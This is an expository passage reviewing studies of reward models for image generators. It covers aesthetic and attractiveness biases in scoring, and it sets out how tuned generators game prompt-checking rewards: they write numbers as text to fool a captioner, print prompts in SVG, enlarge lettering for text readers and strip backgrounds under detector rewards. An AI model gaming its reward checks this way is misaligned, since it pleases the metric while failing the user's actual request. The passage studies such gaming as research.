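Few people ask for a noisy pizza, and a generator that doesn't draw one does little harm. People more often ask for images of negative emotions. For the conference version of their paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), Guo and colleagues edited faces to look happy, angry, fearful or sad, and tested whether a reward model gave the higher score to the face showing the emotion in the prompt. The table shows how often it did.

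| Model | Anger (%) | Fear (%) | Sadness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| HPSv2 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| ImageReward | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv3 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81 percent of the time. One face scored 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid. DanceFlux tended to draw neutral or happy faces when prompted for negative emotions. This evidence is less confounded by image quality than the blur test, because an angry face can be as sharp and well lit as a happy one. An editing program can leave different flaws in different expressions, but BLIP identified the intended emotions with high accuracy, so they were at least recognizable.

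Guo and colleagues also gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea prompts for social criticism, such as a soldier kneeling under a blood-red sky and a masked child beside a polluted river. Flux Krea kept the criticism, while DanceFlux turned it into something more polished. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher in all 20 pairs. Comparing DanceFlux with FLUX.1-dev would have shown the effect of tuning more clearly, since Flux Krea differs from DanceFlux in its starting model as well as its training.

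Real photographs and paintings also scored badly. HPSv3's average score for 2,928 photographs from AVA, a collection that supplied some of the training data for the LAION predictor, was lower than its averages for many generators. Some of these photographs were deliberately blurred or ghostly. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, compared with an average of 12.1 for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures. The Matisse scored this low even though its prompt named Fauvism, the movement it helped to start. About 10,000 paintings from another collection also scored below generated pictures, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

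One objection is that these reward models learned mostly from generated pictures, so paintings are unfamiliar input and their scores mean little. Guo and colleagues answer that generators imitate historical styles on request, so a reward model's scores for those styles matter, whatever the cause of a low score. That is a fair answer for tuning, because a low score affects training the same way regardless of its cause. But a low score for a real Matisse is only indirect evidence about generated imitations, which may look more like the pictures the reward model was trained on. The objection is weaker for photographs, at least for HPSv3, whose training data included real ones.

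### The pull toward attractive faces

A portrait can be sharp, realistic and well composed whether or not its subject is good-looking, so faces offer a way to separate taste from image quality. Mannering and colleagues used this in the study in which 47 people ranked faces in sets of four. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive they found each face.

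The preference for attractive faces held even between the two photographs in a set, where better rendering can hardly explain it. The order of the questions may be a flaw, because someone who had just ranked a face first could have rated it as more attractive to be consistent.

Mannering and colleagues then tested whether reward models had picked up the same habit. They took 100 photographs and used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair color, age or attractiveness, which gave 16,000 pictures. With the neutral caption "a photo of a face", the strength of the attractiveness edit correlated with the scores as follows:

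| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness edit |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For the first four, attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes. The LAION predictor and CLIP showed no such pattern, which suggests that the correlation comes from the votes. Captions that a language model wrote for each picture weakened the correlations, but only ImageReward's disappeared, perhaps because its annotation guide put less weight on personal taste.

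Edits for attractiveness can also change other traits, such as smoothness or apparent age, so these figures probably overstate the effect of attractiveness alone. Real photographs avoid that problem, and on two collections of them, HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels. On 50,000 generated faces with matching prompts, the correlations for four of the preference rewards ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and were lowest for pictures by a version of FLUX.2. A modest correlation can still matter in tuning, because small pushes toward attractive faces can add up across prompts, as they do with vivid color.

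### From a higher score to a prettier face

Mannering and colleagues tested the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" using ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise of a single picture to raise its score, without changing the generator's weights. They ran 20 steps on each of 5,000 pictures with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and a separate network rated the faces from 0, least attractive, to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, the average rating rose from 0.15, which matched the prompt, to 0.87 after optimization, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, the average rating rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

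HPSv2.1 received the prompt throughout, but its score rose as the images stopped matching the prompt. PixArt-α had generated the right kind of face from the original noise, so the mismatch was not because it couldn't draw one. In a longer run with prompts for unattractive, unspecified and attractive faces, attractiveness rose in all three cases. Among the faces whose apparent gender changed, 61 went from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

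This experiment cannot support Mannering and colleagues' claim that preference alignment effectively removes the ability to draw unattractive faces, because the weights never changed. PixArt-α can still draw such faces without noise optimization. ReNO also applies the score while making each picture, so its pressure is much more direct than that of tuning, which ends before the user types a prompt.

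Mannering and colleagues also changed model weights in two fine-tuning runs. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward, using AlignProp, a reward-gradient method similar to DRaFT. They then used DRaFT itself, with PickScore as the reward, to tune a face-only generator that takes no prompt. Over three passes through the training data, predicted attractiveness tended to rise in both models and varied less from face to face. The faces also became younger and more often female. In the second model, faces that a classifier had labeled non-white often changed into ones it labeled white.

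These runs show that tuning shifts the faces a generator draws when the prompt doesn't specify their looks. They don't show that tuning overrides an explicit request, because neither run used a prompt for an unattractive face. DanceFlux is still the best evidence on that point because its weights had changed and it was given explicit prompts, though those prompts concerned the look of whole pictures.

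Automatic ratings of attractiveness also need caution. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61 between three such measures and human ratings. Across successive versions of Midjourney, the measures showed the faces getting closer to ordinary photographs in attractiveness, while human ratings showed the gap widening. Mannering and colleagues' rating network was trained on two of the same sets of labels as these measures. A jump from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but smaller changes could be misleading.

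Alvero and colleagues used prompts that named a person's background, sex and job but never mentioned looks. People rated the faces from all 23 generators in the comparison as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. Preference tuning, the images in the original training data and developers' filtering of those images may all contribute, but the study cannot separate these causes.

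### Whose taste should be the default?

The case for following majority taste is practical. Someone who types "a mountain lake" hasn't specified the light or the colors, so the generator has to choose them. Choosing what most people like will satisfy more users than any other single choice. On this view, blur and muddy color are usually defects that a product should avoid.

Guo and colleagues accept that one taste is statistically the most common, but argue that an explicit request must override it. They say clarity is the only quality they tested that could count as a technical matter, and even blur can suggest motion or a mood. People use image generators partly for the control they offer, and a photo editor that refused to blur a picture would seem absurd. Guo and colleagues also reject safety as a reason to override a request, because a sad or grotesque picture isn't dangerous just because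 it is unpleasant.

The two positions conflict less than Guo and colleagues' term "aesthetic authoritarianism" suggests. A default applies only to what the prompt leaves open, so it should not affect anything the user explicitly requests. It is hard to defend a generator that ignores such a request by saying that most users want attractive pictures, because Nano Banana's results show that a generator can satisfy those users and still follow the request. Prompts that only imply a mood are harder. "A funeral in the rain" does not mention gloom, but golden light and glowing colors would be wrong, and a developer has to decide how far such implications should override the default.

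A single preference score is poorly suited to that decision, since an image's good looks can make up for being less faithful to the prompt. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that their preference reward does not explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, and they use the checklists for that.

The practical argument also assumes that a reward model's taste is in fact the majority's. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, give reason to doubt it. They had about 200 people rate roughly 5,000 generated pictures, with 15 ratings for each. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating but 0.44 with individual people's ratings, so it did capture something of the shared taste. They then had a language model rewrite prompts for FLUX.2 over several rounds, keeping whichever version scored highest, and asked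 people to compare the results:

| Pictures | Rating on an Elo scale |
|---|---|
| Optimized for the viewer's own taste | 1,065 |
| Optimized for another person's taste | 1,038 |
| Not optimized | 1,016 |
| Optimized for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimized for Q-Align, a general quality score | 922 |

On the usual Elo scale, people would choose the untouched picture over the one optimized for HPSv3 about 58 percent of the time. Optimizing a score that predicts average taste fairly well therefore produced pictures that people liked less on average. Even a developer who only wants to please the majority has reason to be wary of optimizing such a score heavily.

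The same table gives only moderate support to the claim that everyone needs a different default. Pictures tailored to someone else still beat the untouched ones, and tailoring them to the viewer roughly doubled that advantage. The study covered 18 prompts and the tastes of six people, and the personal scores came from Maerten and colleagues' own model. Individual tastes do differ, but so far they are hard to predict. On pairs of pictures that people ranked in opposite orders, where a single score for everyone must average 50 percent accuracy, the model was right 61 percent of the time for people in its training data and 55 percent for new people.

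*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, raises another objection. It argues that training on present taste suppresses the kind of work that people reject at first, and that a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the academic paintings of its day. The example is well chosen, but most art that people reject stays rejected, so a low score is not evidence of hidden merit. Letting explicit requests override the default would answer part of the objection. It would help less with a style that nobody can yet describe in a prompt, because a generator could produce it only by chance, and only if tuning had left its output varied enough.

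Guo and colleagues also fear a loop in which people get used to polished pictures and vote for more of them, and those votes train the next generation of models. None of their experiments tests this, but Alvero and colleagues found that generated faces can change how people judge real ones. In an experiment with 570 people, some first saw job applicants with AI-generated faces, and others saw applicants with ordinary photographs. Both groups then evaluated the same real candidates. The first group would have advanced 72.5 percent of them to an interview, and the second 77.4 percent. The generated faces were chosen to be highly attractive and also differed from the photographs in polish and regularity, so the experiment does not show which quality mattered or how strong the effect would be with a generator's typical output.

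## Can a generator cheat a reward that checks the prompt?

To keep a generator from putting good looks ahead of the user's request, a developer can reward it for passing a check based on the prompt, such as an object detector, a text reader or a list of questions. This check measures faithfulness more directly than votes do, but a generator can still pass it with a picture the user would reject.

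This can happen when the check is fooled and passes a picture that lacks the property it tests, as when a program reports six turtles in a picture of eight. It can also happen when the check is correct but incomplete. In the toy shop example, the sign does read OPEN, but the check doesn't cover the smeared street. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask a person the check's question about the same picture. If the person's answer differs, the check was fooled. If the person agrees with the check but still dislikes the picture, the check is incomplete.

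### Writing the number instead of drawing it

An early case of a fooled check comes from the 2023 experiments of Black and colleagues. They had LLaVA, a vision-language model, answer the question "what is happening in this image?" and compared its description with the prompt. The comparison used BERTScore, which turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context. If p₁ to pₙ are the lists for the words in the prompt, and d₁, d₂ and so on are those for the description, the reward is

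(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(pᵢ, dⱼ)

The formula matches each word in the prompt to the most similar word in the description, then averages these similarities. Extra words in the description do not lower the score.

On prompts for animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, the pictures matched the prompts much better after training. Nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, although cartoon style was not part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data may have shown such scenes mostly as illustrations, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. They tested neither explanation, and only the second would be a weakness in the reward.

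When a prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image. One image showed eight turtles below the text "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA accepted the text as the number.

Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, a term from earlier research on CLIP. LLaVA processes pictures with CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captioned web images. Text in those images often repeats words from the caption, as on a book cover or a shop sign, so the encoder probably learned to represent a written word much like the thing it names. Rough spelling can be enough, because the encoder responds to overall resemblance. Counting is harder, since the model has to separate the animals and keep a tally. When a picture contains both a written "six" and eight turtles, the writing can determine LLaVA's description. The reward only compares that description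 with the prompt, so it can't distinguish whether "six" came from counting or from reading.

*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes a similar hack in a model that draws by writing SVG code, a format in which text commands define shapes. SVG has a command for lettering, and the model learned to use it to print the entire prompt on the picture, which raised rewards based on CLIP similarity. The developers stopped this by deleting lettering commands before drawing the picture. This fix doesn't work for an ordinary image generator, whose letters are pixels like everything else. Blanking out all lettering would also spoil pictures that are supposed to contain some.

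### Text readers and oversized letters

*VAR RL Done Right* (2026) describes a lettering reward that compares the text reader's transcription with the requested text by

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a character. If the reader transcribes a sign for "OPEN" as "OPFN", the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The full reward also takes account of how confident the reader is in each word, which probably favors large, clear letters.

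Developers design text readers to recover words from poor print, so a reward that relies on one can overlook malformed letters. A sign whose E has a fourth bar may still be read as "OPEN" and score 1.0. *TextPecker* (2026) criticizes earlier text-reader rewards for missing such structural faults and scoring malformed letters too confidently. *TextAlign* (2026) notes that standard readers output only a string, with no judgment of the letters' shapes. The check is incomplete if a person can also read the word, since it never tested those shapes, but its result is wrong if a person sees only scribble.

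The lettering reward that Ban and colleagues used for Ideogram 4 has a different gap: a picture can contain gibberish and still earn most of the score. A vision-language model transcribes the picture without seeing the prompt, so it can't copy the requested words from there. Half the score depends on whether the requested text appears exactly somewhere in the transcription, 30 percent on approximate similarity, and 20 percent on the share of requested words found. Gibberish elsewhere in the picture doesn't lower the exact-match part or the share of words found.

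The blurred storefront from He and colleagues' run also resulted from an incomplete check, since the reward was for lettering. Training on lettering made the generator worse at other parts of a prompt, and its score on a separate benchmark of objects, colors and positions fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Pictures made from the same prompt also became more alike.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *GDRO* how a generator can exploit a reward from a text reader. When they tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, the letters became large, bold and upright until they crowded out the rest of the picture. In one case, a giant banner replaced the map entirely.

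The reader's errors help explain this. It gave one sign only 0.50 because the lettering was slanted, although a person could see that the words were correct. A larger, upright version scored 1.0. The reader rejected correct words here rather than accepting wrong ones, and such rejections push the generator toward text that is easy for the reader to process.

Wang and colleagues then showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures and asked them to pick the best in each set for text accuracy, agreement with the prompt and general quality. Participants could also declare the three tuned models tied. The study included GDRO, the team's own tuning method. The last three columns give the share of votes.

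| Model | Text reader's score | Text accuracy (%) | Agreement with prompt (%) | Quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.58 | 1.9 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier version | 0.87 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, later version | 0.95 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| Tie between tuned models | | 82.6 | 13.8 | 7.1 |

Five in six votes on text accuracy were ties, so people could notice little improvement from the rise from 0.87 to 0.95. The later version also won fewer votes for agreement with the prompt and for quality. The untuned model spelled worst, yet people chose it for agreement with the prompt almost three times as often as the later version. The study was small and its organizers were promoting a competing method, but the vote on text accuracy does not favor that method.

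### What a detector rewards and ignores

One of Wang and colleagues' test prompts for detector-based training was "A photo of a yellow dining table and a pink dog." The reward comes from GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures with an object detector. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, explain that the training version gives credit for the number and color of each requested object, and for its position if the prompt specifies one. The reward is the average of these credits. For this prompt, various features of a picture would affect it as follows:

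| Feature of the picture | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| A recognizable table and a recognizable dog | credit for each |
| The table is yellow and the dog is pink | credit for each |
| A second dog | less credit for the number of dogs |
| A cat that nobody asked for | none |
| A fifth leg on the dog | none, if the detector still labels it a dog |
| An empty background | none |
| A flat drawing instead of a photo | none |

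The last two rows describe the damage to the images. Wang and colleagues' generators lost most of the detail in their pictures, and those with the highest scores produced almost flat drawings. The same kind of damage appeared in He and colleagues' detector run, where HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73. The drop was larger than in their text-reader run, but the detector run was also more than three times as long.

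The generator probably removed backgrounds because objects are easier to detect in plain scenes. That would also explain why Hong and colleagues got plain, object-centered pictures with a different detector. Even a slight gain in detection would be enough, because the detector doesn't check backgrounds and nothing in the reward favors detailed ones. Zhang and Liu found the same pale background in every picture from a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on this reward without a KL penalty.

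These checks are incomplete, and a more accurate detector would not make them complete. A better counter would have rejected the eight turtles, but the flat picture would still pass because it does contain a yellow table and a pink dog. Deformed objects often pass for the same reason. Hong and colleagues' prompt-match model gave the clean and flawed pictures the same score in 149 of 202 pairs, slightly more often than their detector did.

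A second prompt-based score may not reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues graded their detector-tuned pictures with UnifiedReward on a scale of 1 to 5. In the most heavily tuned version, agreement with the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45, while coherence fell from 3.62 to 3.51 and style from 3.24 to 3.09. They explain that the prompts describe little besides the objects, so a picture can lose detail without contradicting them. This explanation is mostly right, but the prompts they print all begin with "A photo of", so a flat drawing does contradict them.

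Developers can close some gaps by changing the rule. GenEval's official rule passes a picture with at least the requested number of objects, so five trains would satisfy a prompt for two. The training version gives full marks only for the exact number. In Zhang and Liu's tests, 13 percent of the untuned model's pictures passed the official rule but failed the exact one because they had extra objects. After tuning, fewer than 3 percent did. This worked because a detector can check the missing requirement by counting objects, but it can't check that way whether a picture looks like a photo.

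A detector's categories can also change what the generator draws. For "a purple bear", untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a purple toy. The detector has a separate category for teddy bears, so it found no bear and failed the picture. When Zhang and Liu counted teddy bears as bears, every sampled picture passed. A version tuned with a KL penalty kept drawing toys, but the version tuned without the penalty switched to an animal and passed every time. As with the slanted sign, the check rejected a picture that a user might well accept. The prompt does not specify a toy or an animal, so the new picture matched the detector's labels better but was not clearly more faithful to the prompt.

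Training with a detector-based reward also teaches the generator real skills. In the same study, tuning with the KL penalty raised the share of pictures with two objects correctly arranged from 16 to 94 percent on prompts not used in training.

### Toys in the steam

Ban and colleagues told the language model that writes their checklist questions to cover every detail of the prompt, including style. Even so, training FLUX.2 on this checklist alone made it worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the tuned model's pictures to the original's in only 36.6 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 did so in 36.7 percent. On another 791 prompts, the tuned model won 33.6 percent. With Gemini as the judge, training on the checklist alone was worse than training on either preference reward alone.

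In the sample pictures, the tuned model washed out detail and dropped requested styles and scenery. One would expect an incomplete check to lead to the loss of detail, since few prompts mention fine texture or pleasing light.

The missing styles and scenery are harder to explain, since the checklist was supposed to cover them. A generator can fail the one question about style and still score higher if a plainer picture makes two other things easier to recognize. The judge may also have wrongly accepted a faint trace of the style. Ban and colleagues did not report the judge's answers for these pictures, and no human annotators audited the questions, so the cause is uncertain. The win rates measure overall preference and don't show whether the pictures became more or less faithful to the prompt.

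A checklist can also lead a generator to add objects the prompt didn't ask for. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. A model tuned jointly on the checklist and a preference reward also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the extra object making a required concept easier to recognize.

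The dependencies between questions can make such an addition pay. Suppose the checklist asks whether there is a cup of tea, whether steam rises from it, whether there are toys, whether the toys consist of steam and whether they look ghostly. The questions about steam toys and ghostliness count only if the judge finds toys at all. Suppose also that the judge always finds the tea and the steam, but recognizes the faint toys only 60 percent of the time. Missing them fails three questions at once, so the average score is

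(2 + 3 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.76

With a solid horse on the table, the judge always finds a toy. Even if the horse never helps with the other two questions, the average rises to

(2 + 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.84

These figures are invented, but they show how a generator can earn a higher reward by including an object that spoils the idea of the picture. Every "yes" in this example is correct, but the check is incomplete because it covers whether toys are present and not the word "only". If the judge accepted the wooden horse as a toy made of steam, it would also be making an error.

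One picture is not enough to show that the checklist caused the addition, because the preference reward was also active in that run and had led FLUX.2 to add generic decoration when used on its own. Using both rewards was still beneficial despite such additions. With the Arena reward as the preference score, the combination beat the original model in 58.9 percent of comparisons.

Ban and colleagues' second checklist penalizes such additions, but applying it to every prompt removed harmless background detail along with some of the unwanted decoration. One picture ended up with a plain white background, because an empty background always passes a test for unwanted additions.

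## Are wrong combinations of objects a reward problem or a lack of ability?

Before any tuning on a detector, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium arranged two objects as the prompt asked in only 16 percent of its pictures, so the detector reward cannot have caused that mistake. It is a compositional failure, in which a model can draw each part of a scene but combines the parts wrongly. Five kinds are common:

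| Failure | Prompt | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "a carrot and a couch" | a couch and no carrot |
| Attribute on the wrong object | "a purple cup and a yellow bench" | a yellow cup on a purple bench |
| Wrong count | "four giraffes" | three giraffes |
| Wrong relation | "a cup left of an umbrella" | the cup on the right |
| Ignored negation | "a street with no cars" | a street with parked cars |

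A hacked reward can produce any of these, but so can a generator that nobody has tuned.

### Why generators combine things wrongly

One possible cause is the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the generator. CLIP's bag-of-words weakness, its tendency to ignore word order, suggests that the encoder may produce nearly the same numbers for "a cup left of an umbrella" and "an umbrella left of a cup". If so, the generator cannot distinguish the two requests.

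Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, compared three sizes of the IF generator, all with the same text encoder. From the smallest to the largest, the share of correct pictures rose from 53 to 74 percent for prompts with two objects and from 14 to 35 percent for prompts with two colored objects. For prompts that specified a position, it rose only from 10 to 13 percent. They suggest that positions may need different training data or a better text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a new encoder but got positions right only 6 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for version 1.5.

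Even with a good encoding, the generator has to apply each word to the right part of the picture. It does this through attention. For patch i of the picture and word j of the prompt, the network computes two lists of numbers of length d, a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ, and gives the word the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The patch then receives a weighted average of information from all the words. If the patches that become the cup give weight to "yellow" as well as "cup", the cup may come out yellow. Ghosh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 swapped the colors of two objects much more often than the largest IF model did. Mixed attention would explain this, but so would an encoder that ties a color to the wrong noun, and we can't tell from the finished pictures which is responsible.

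Another possible cause is that some combinations, such as a blue cow, are rare in the training data. Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION's collection of web images for pictures that matched their prompts. They found a correct picture for 22 percent of two-object prompts, 3 percent of position prompts and none of the prompts with two colored objects. These results probably overstate how rare such pictures are, because the search used CLIP, which is bad at these distinctions. Examples of negation may also be rare in the training data. Captions usually describe what a picture contains, so a caption with the word "cars" nearly always accompanies a picture of cars.

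### How GenEval checks a picture

Ghosh and colleagues built GenEval to measure most of these failures separately. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, one colored object, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects in different colors. The prompts follow templates such as "a photo of a [color] [object]", filled in from 80 kinds of object and 11 colors. Each generator produces four images per prompt, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores.

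The Mask2Former detector finds and outlines the objects. For counting prompts, the program keeps only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, because the detector otherwise detects too many copies. The program checks position by comparing the centers of the objects' bounding boxes. To check color, it crops the picture to one object, paints the background gray and uses CLIP to classify the object's color. For prompts with two colored objects, the cropping and painting raised agreement with people from 0.01 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

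The team also collected five people's judgments on each of 1,200 pictures. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched their verdict 91 percent of the time. CLIPScore reached 80 percent overall, slightly below GenEval, but trailed it by 22 points on counting. These figures apply to the generators of 2023. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, notes that GenEval has since drifted away from human judgment as generators improved.

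*T2I-CompBench++* (2023) covers more kinds of combination, with 8,000 prompts about attributes (including color, shape and texture), numbers, relations and mixtures of these. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024), the benchmark uses a question-answering model to check attributes and a detector to check numbers and positions. For other relations, such as one object acting on another, its measures include CLIP similarity. This is a weak choice because these relations often depend on word order, which CLIP handles poorly. *CompAlign* (2025) notes that most of the prompts involve at most two things. Neither benchmark has a category for negation.

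### What changed after tuning on GenEval

Liu and colleagues used GenEval's checks as the reward when they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. They wrote training prompts from the same templates, removed any that matched the test prompts, and favored the model's weak skills. For every seven position prompts, there were five for counting, three for two colored objects, and one each for single colors and pairs of objects. The counting reward was

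1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75.

The overall score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, both with and without a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues broke down only the run with the penalty by category. Zhang and Liu later tested both versions under the stricter rule that also fails pictures with extra objects:

| Category | Official rule: untuned | Official rule: KL penalty | Strict rule: untuned | Strict rule: KL penalty | Strict rule: no penalty |
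|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| One color | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Two colored objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The penalty made little difference to composition but improved how the pictures looked. With it, the average ImageReward score rose to 1.03 instead of falling. Later variants of the method have scored slightly higher on GenEval, up to 0.97 according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

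The result for positions also bears on the text encoder explanation, because Flow-GRPO raised the score to 0.99 by training the network that predicts the velocity, without changing the text encoders. The encoders must therefore have already distinguished "left of" from "right of", at least in these short prompts.

Much of the improvement carried over to new prompts. In another run, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others. The overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, and the position score from 0.26 to 0.84. After training to draw two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.

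On T2I-CompBench++, the score for 2D positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the score for numbers of objects rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while the score for texture fell from 0.73 to 0.72. The benchmark uses a different detector from the one used in training, so the generator had learned more than how to exploit the training detector's quirks.

### Was the ability there all along?

Training on a generator's own pictures could raise a score in two ways. It could make correct pictures more common when the generator already draws them now and then, or it could teach the generator something its pictures never showed. Three tests help to distinguish a hack, a gap in the reward and a lack of ability:

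| Cause of the error | Compare with the untuned model | Sample many pictures from the untuned model | Tune it with a reward for the missing requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked reward | the error was rarer before tuning | correct pictures are easy to find | the error becomes rare |
| Requirement missing from the reward | the error was about as common | some pictures are correct | the error becomes rarer |
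| Lack of ability | the error was about as common | almost no pictures are correct | the error persists, unless skill carries over from other prompts |

Tuning causes some compositional failures, as a comparison with the untuned model shows. The prompt "A white sandwich" succeeded 28 percent of the time before tuning, 84 percent after tuning with the KL penalty, and 3 percent after tuning without it. But only ten of the 553 prompts became more than 10 percentage points worse without the penalty, and only one did with it.

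In the same comparison, tuning on HPSv3 made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium follow Ban and colleagues' difficult prompts less faithfully, but the untuned model had already failed 67 percent of the checklist questions.

For the sampling test, Zhang and Liu drew 32 pictures per prompt and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k pictures is correct. If m of n pictures are correct, the estimate is

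pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. With 4 correct pictures out of 32, for example, a random set of eight contains a correct one about 70 percent of the time.

The results depended on the skill. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and single colors, the untuned model got 347 of the 353 prompts right at least once. One picture from the tuned model was as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 from the untuned one. The untuned model already had the ability, and tuning made it reliable, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening.

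On position prompts, by contrast, even the best of 128 untuned pictures was correct for only 89 percent of the prompts, while a single tuned picture was correct 94 percent of the time. The untuned model failed all of its first 32 tries on 31 of these prompts, and the tuned model got those 31 right 93 percent of the time. On the same 31 prompts, the untuned model drew both objects, such as a cup and an umbrella, in 28 percent of its pictures but arranged them correctly in only 5 percent of these. Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain unlocking. Prompts with two colored objects showed some of both kinds of gain.

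A generator can improve on a prompt it never gets right because the same weights serve every prompt. A small training step on prompt c changes the log-probability of a picture x′ for another prompt c′ by approximately

η ∇ln p(x′ | c′) · ∇J(c)

where η is the size of the step and J(c) is the average reward for prompt c. If the model fails on both prompts for the same reason, such as paying little attention to position words, the two gradients should point in similar directions. Success on one prompt then also makes correct pictures for the other more likely. This account fits the results, though Zhang and Liu did not measure the gradients.

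Their smaller training run suggests that the model does not learn "left of" all at once. They trained it only on position prompts and left out 20 kinds of object. After 78,000 pictures, it succeeded 45 percent of the time on prompts it had never solved before if both objects had appeared in training, compared with 11 percent if one object was new and 14 percent if both were.

This study is weakened by using the same detector to provide the reward and judge the results. Bhatnagar had people label pictures from the same two models on 398 new prompts. When the prompt didn't specify a position, at least one of three untuned pictures was correct for 76.2 percent of prompts, and a single tuned picture was correct for 75.9 percent. When the prompt specified a position, at least one of eight untuned pictures was correct for only 51.9 percent of prompts, while a single tuned picture was correct for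 92.4 percent.

Human judgments therefore confirmed the contrast between positions and other skills, but Bhatnagar also found that a similar detector favored the tuned model. The detector passed 90 percent of the tuned model's pictures that people judged correct, but only 79 percent of the correct pictures selected from the untuned model's output. Zhang and Liu's figures may overstate the gains for the same reason.

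A model that fails a prompt many times may still be able to solve it. Within 128 tries, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the untuned one did not. Bhatnagar then gave the untuned model 1,024 tries at each of these, and it solved ten. An ability that appears only once in several hundred pictures is of almost no use to a user, however. Eight of the ten prompts that remained unsolved combined a position with unusual colors, as in "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

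Bhatnagar's data also allow a check on the formula for the ideal tuned generator, p*. If the reward were 1 for a correct picture and 0 for a wrong one, then under the formula tuning would multiply the odds of success by exp(1/β) on every prompt. The odds rose by a factor of about six on average, but the increase varied far more between prompts than sampling noise could explain. An exact match was unlikely because real training gives partial credit and stops short of the ideal. Still, the variation is further evidence that tuning did more than make every prompt's existing successes more common by the same factor.

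Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of swapping the reward. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 separately on ImageReward and on a detector's average confidence that the requested objects were present. That confidence was 0.098 for the untuned model, 0.114 after training on ImageReward and 0.226 after training on the detector. The gain was about as large for kinds of object left out of training.

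The generator could evidently include more of the requested objects than it did when trained with ImageReward, so the missing objects in that run look more like a gap in the reward than a limit of the model. The test was not clean, because the training prompts changed along with the reward, and the detector that provided the new reward also measured the result.

### Which errors persist in current models

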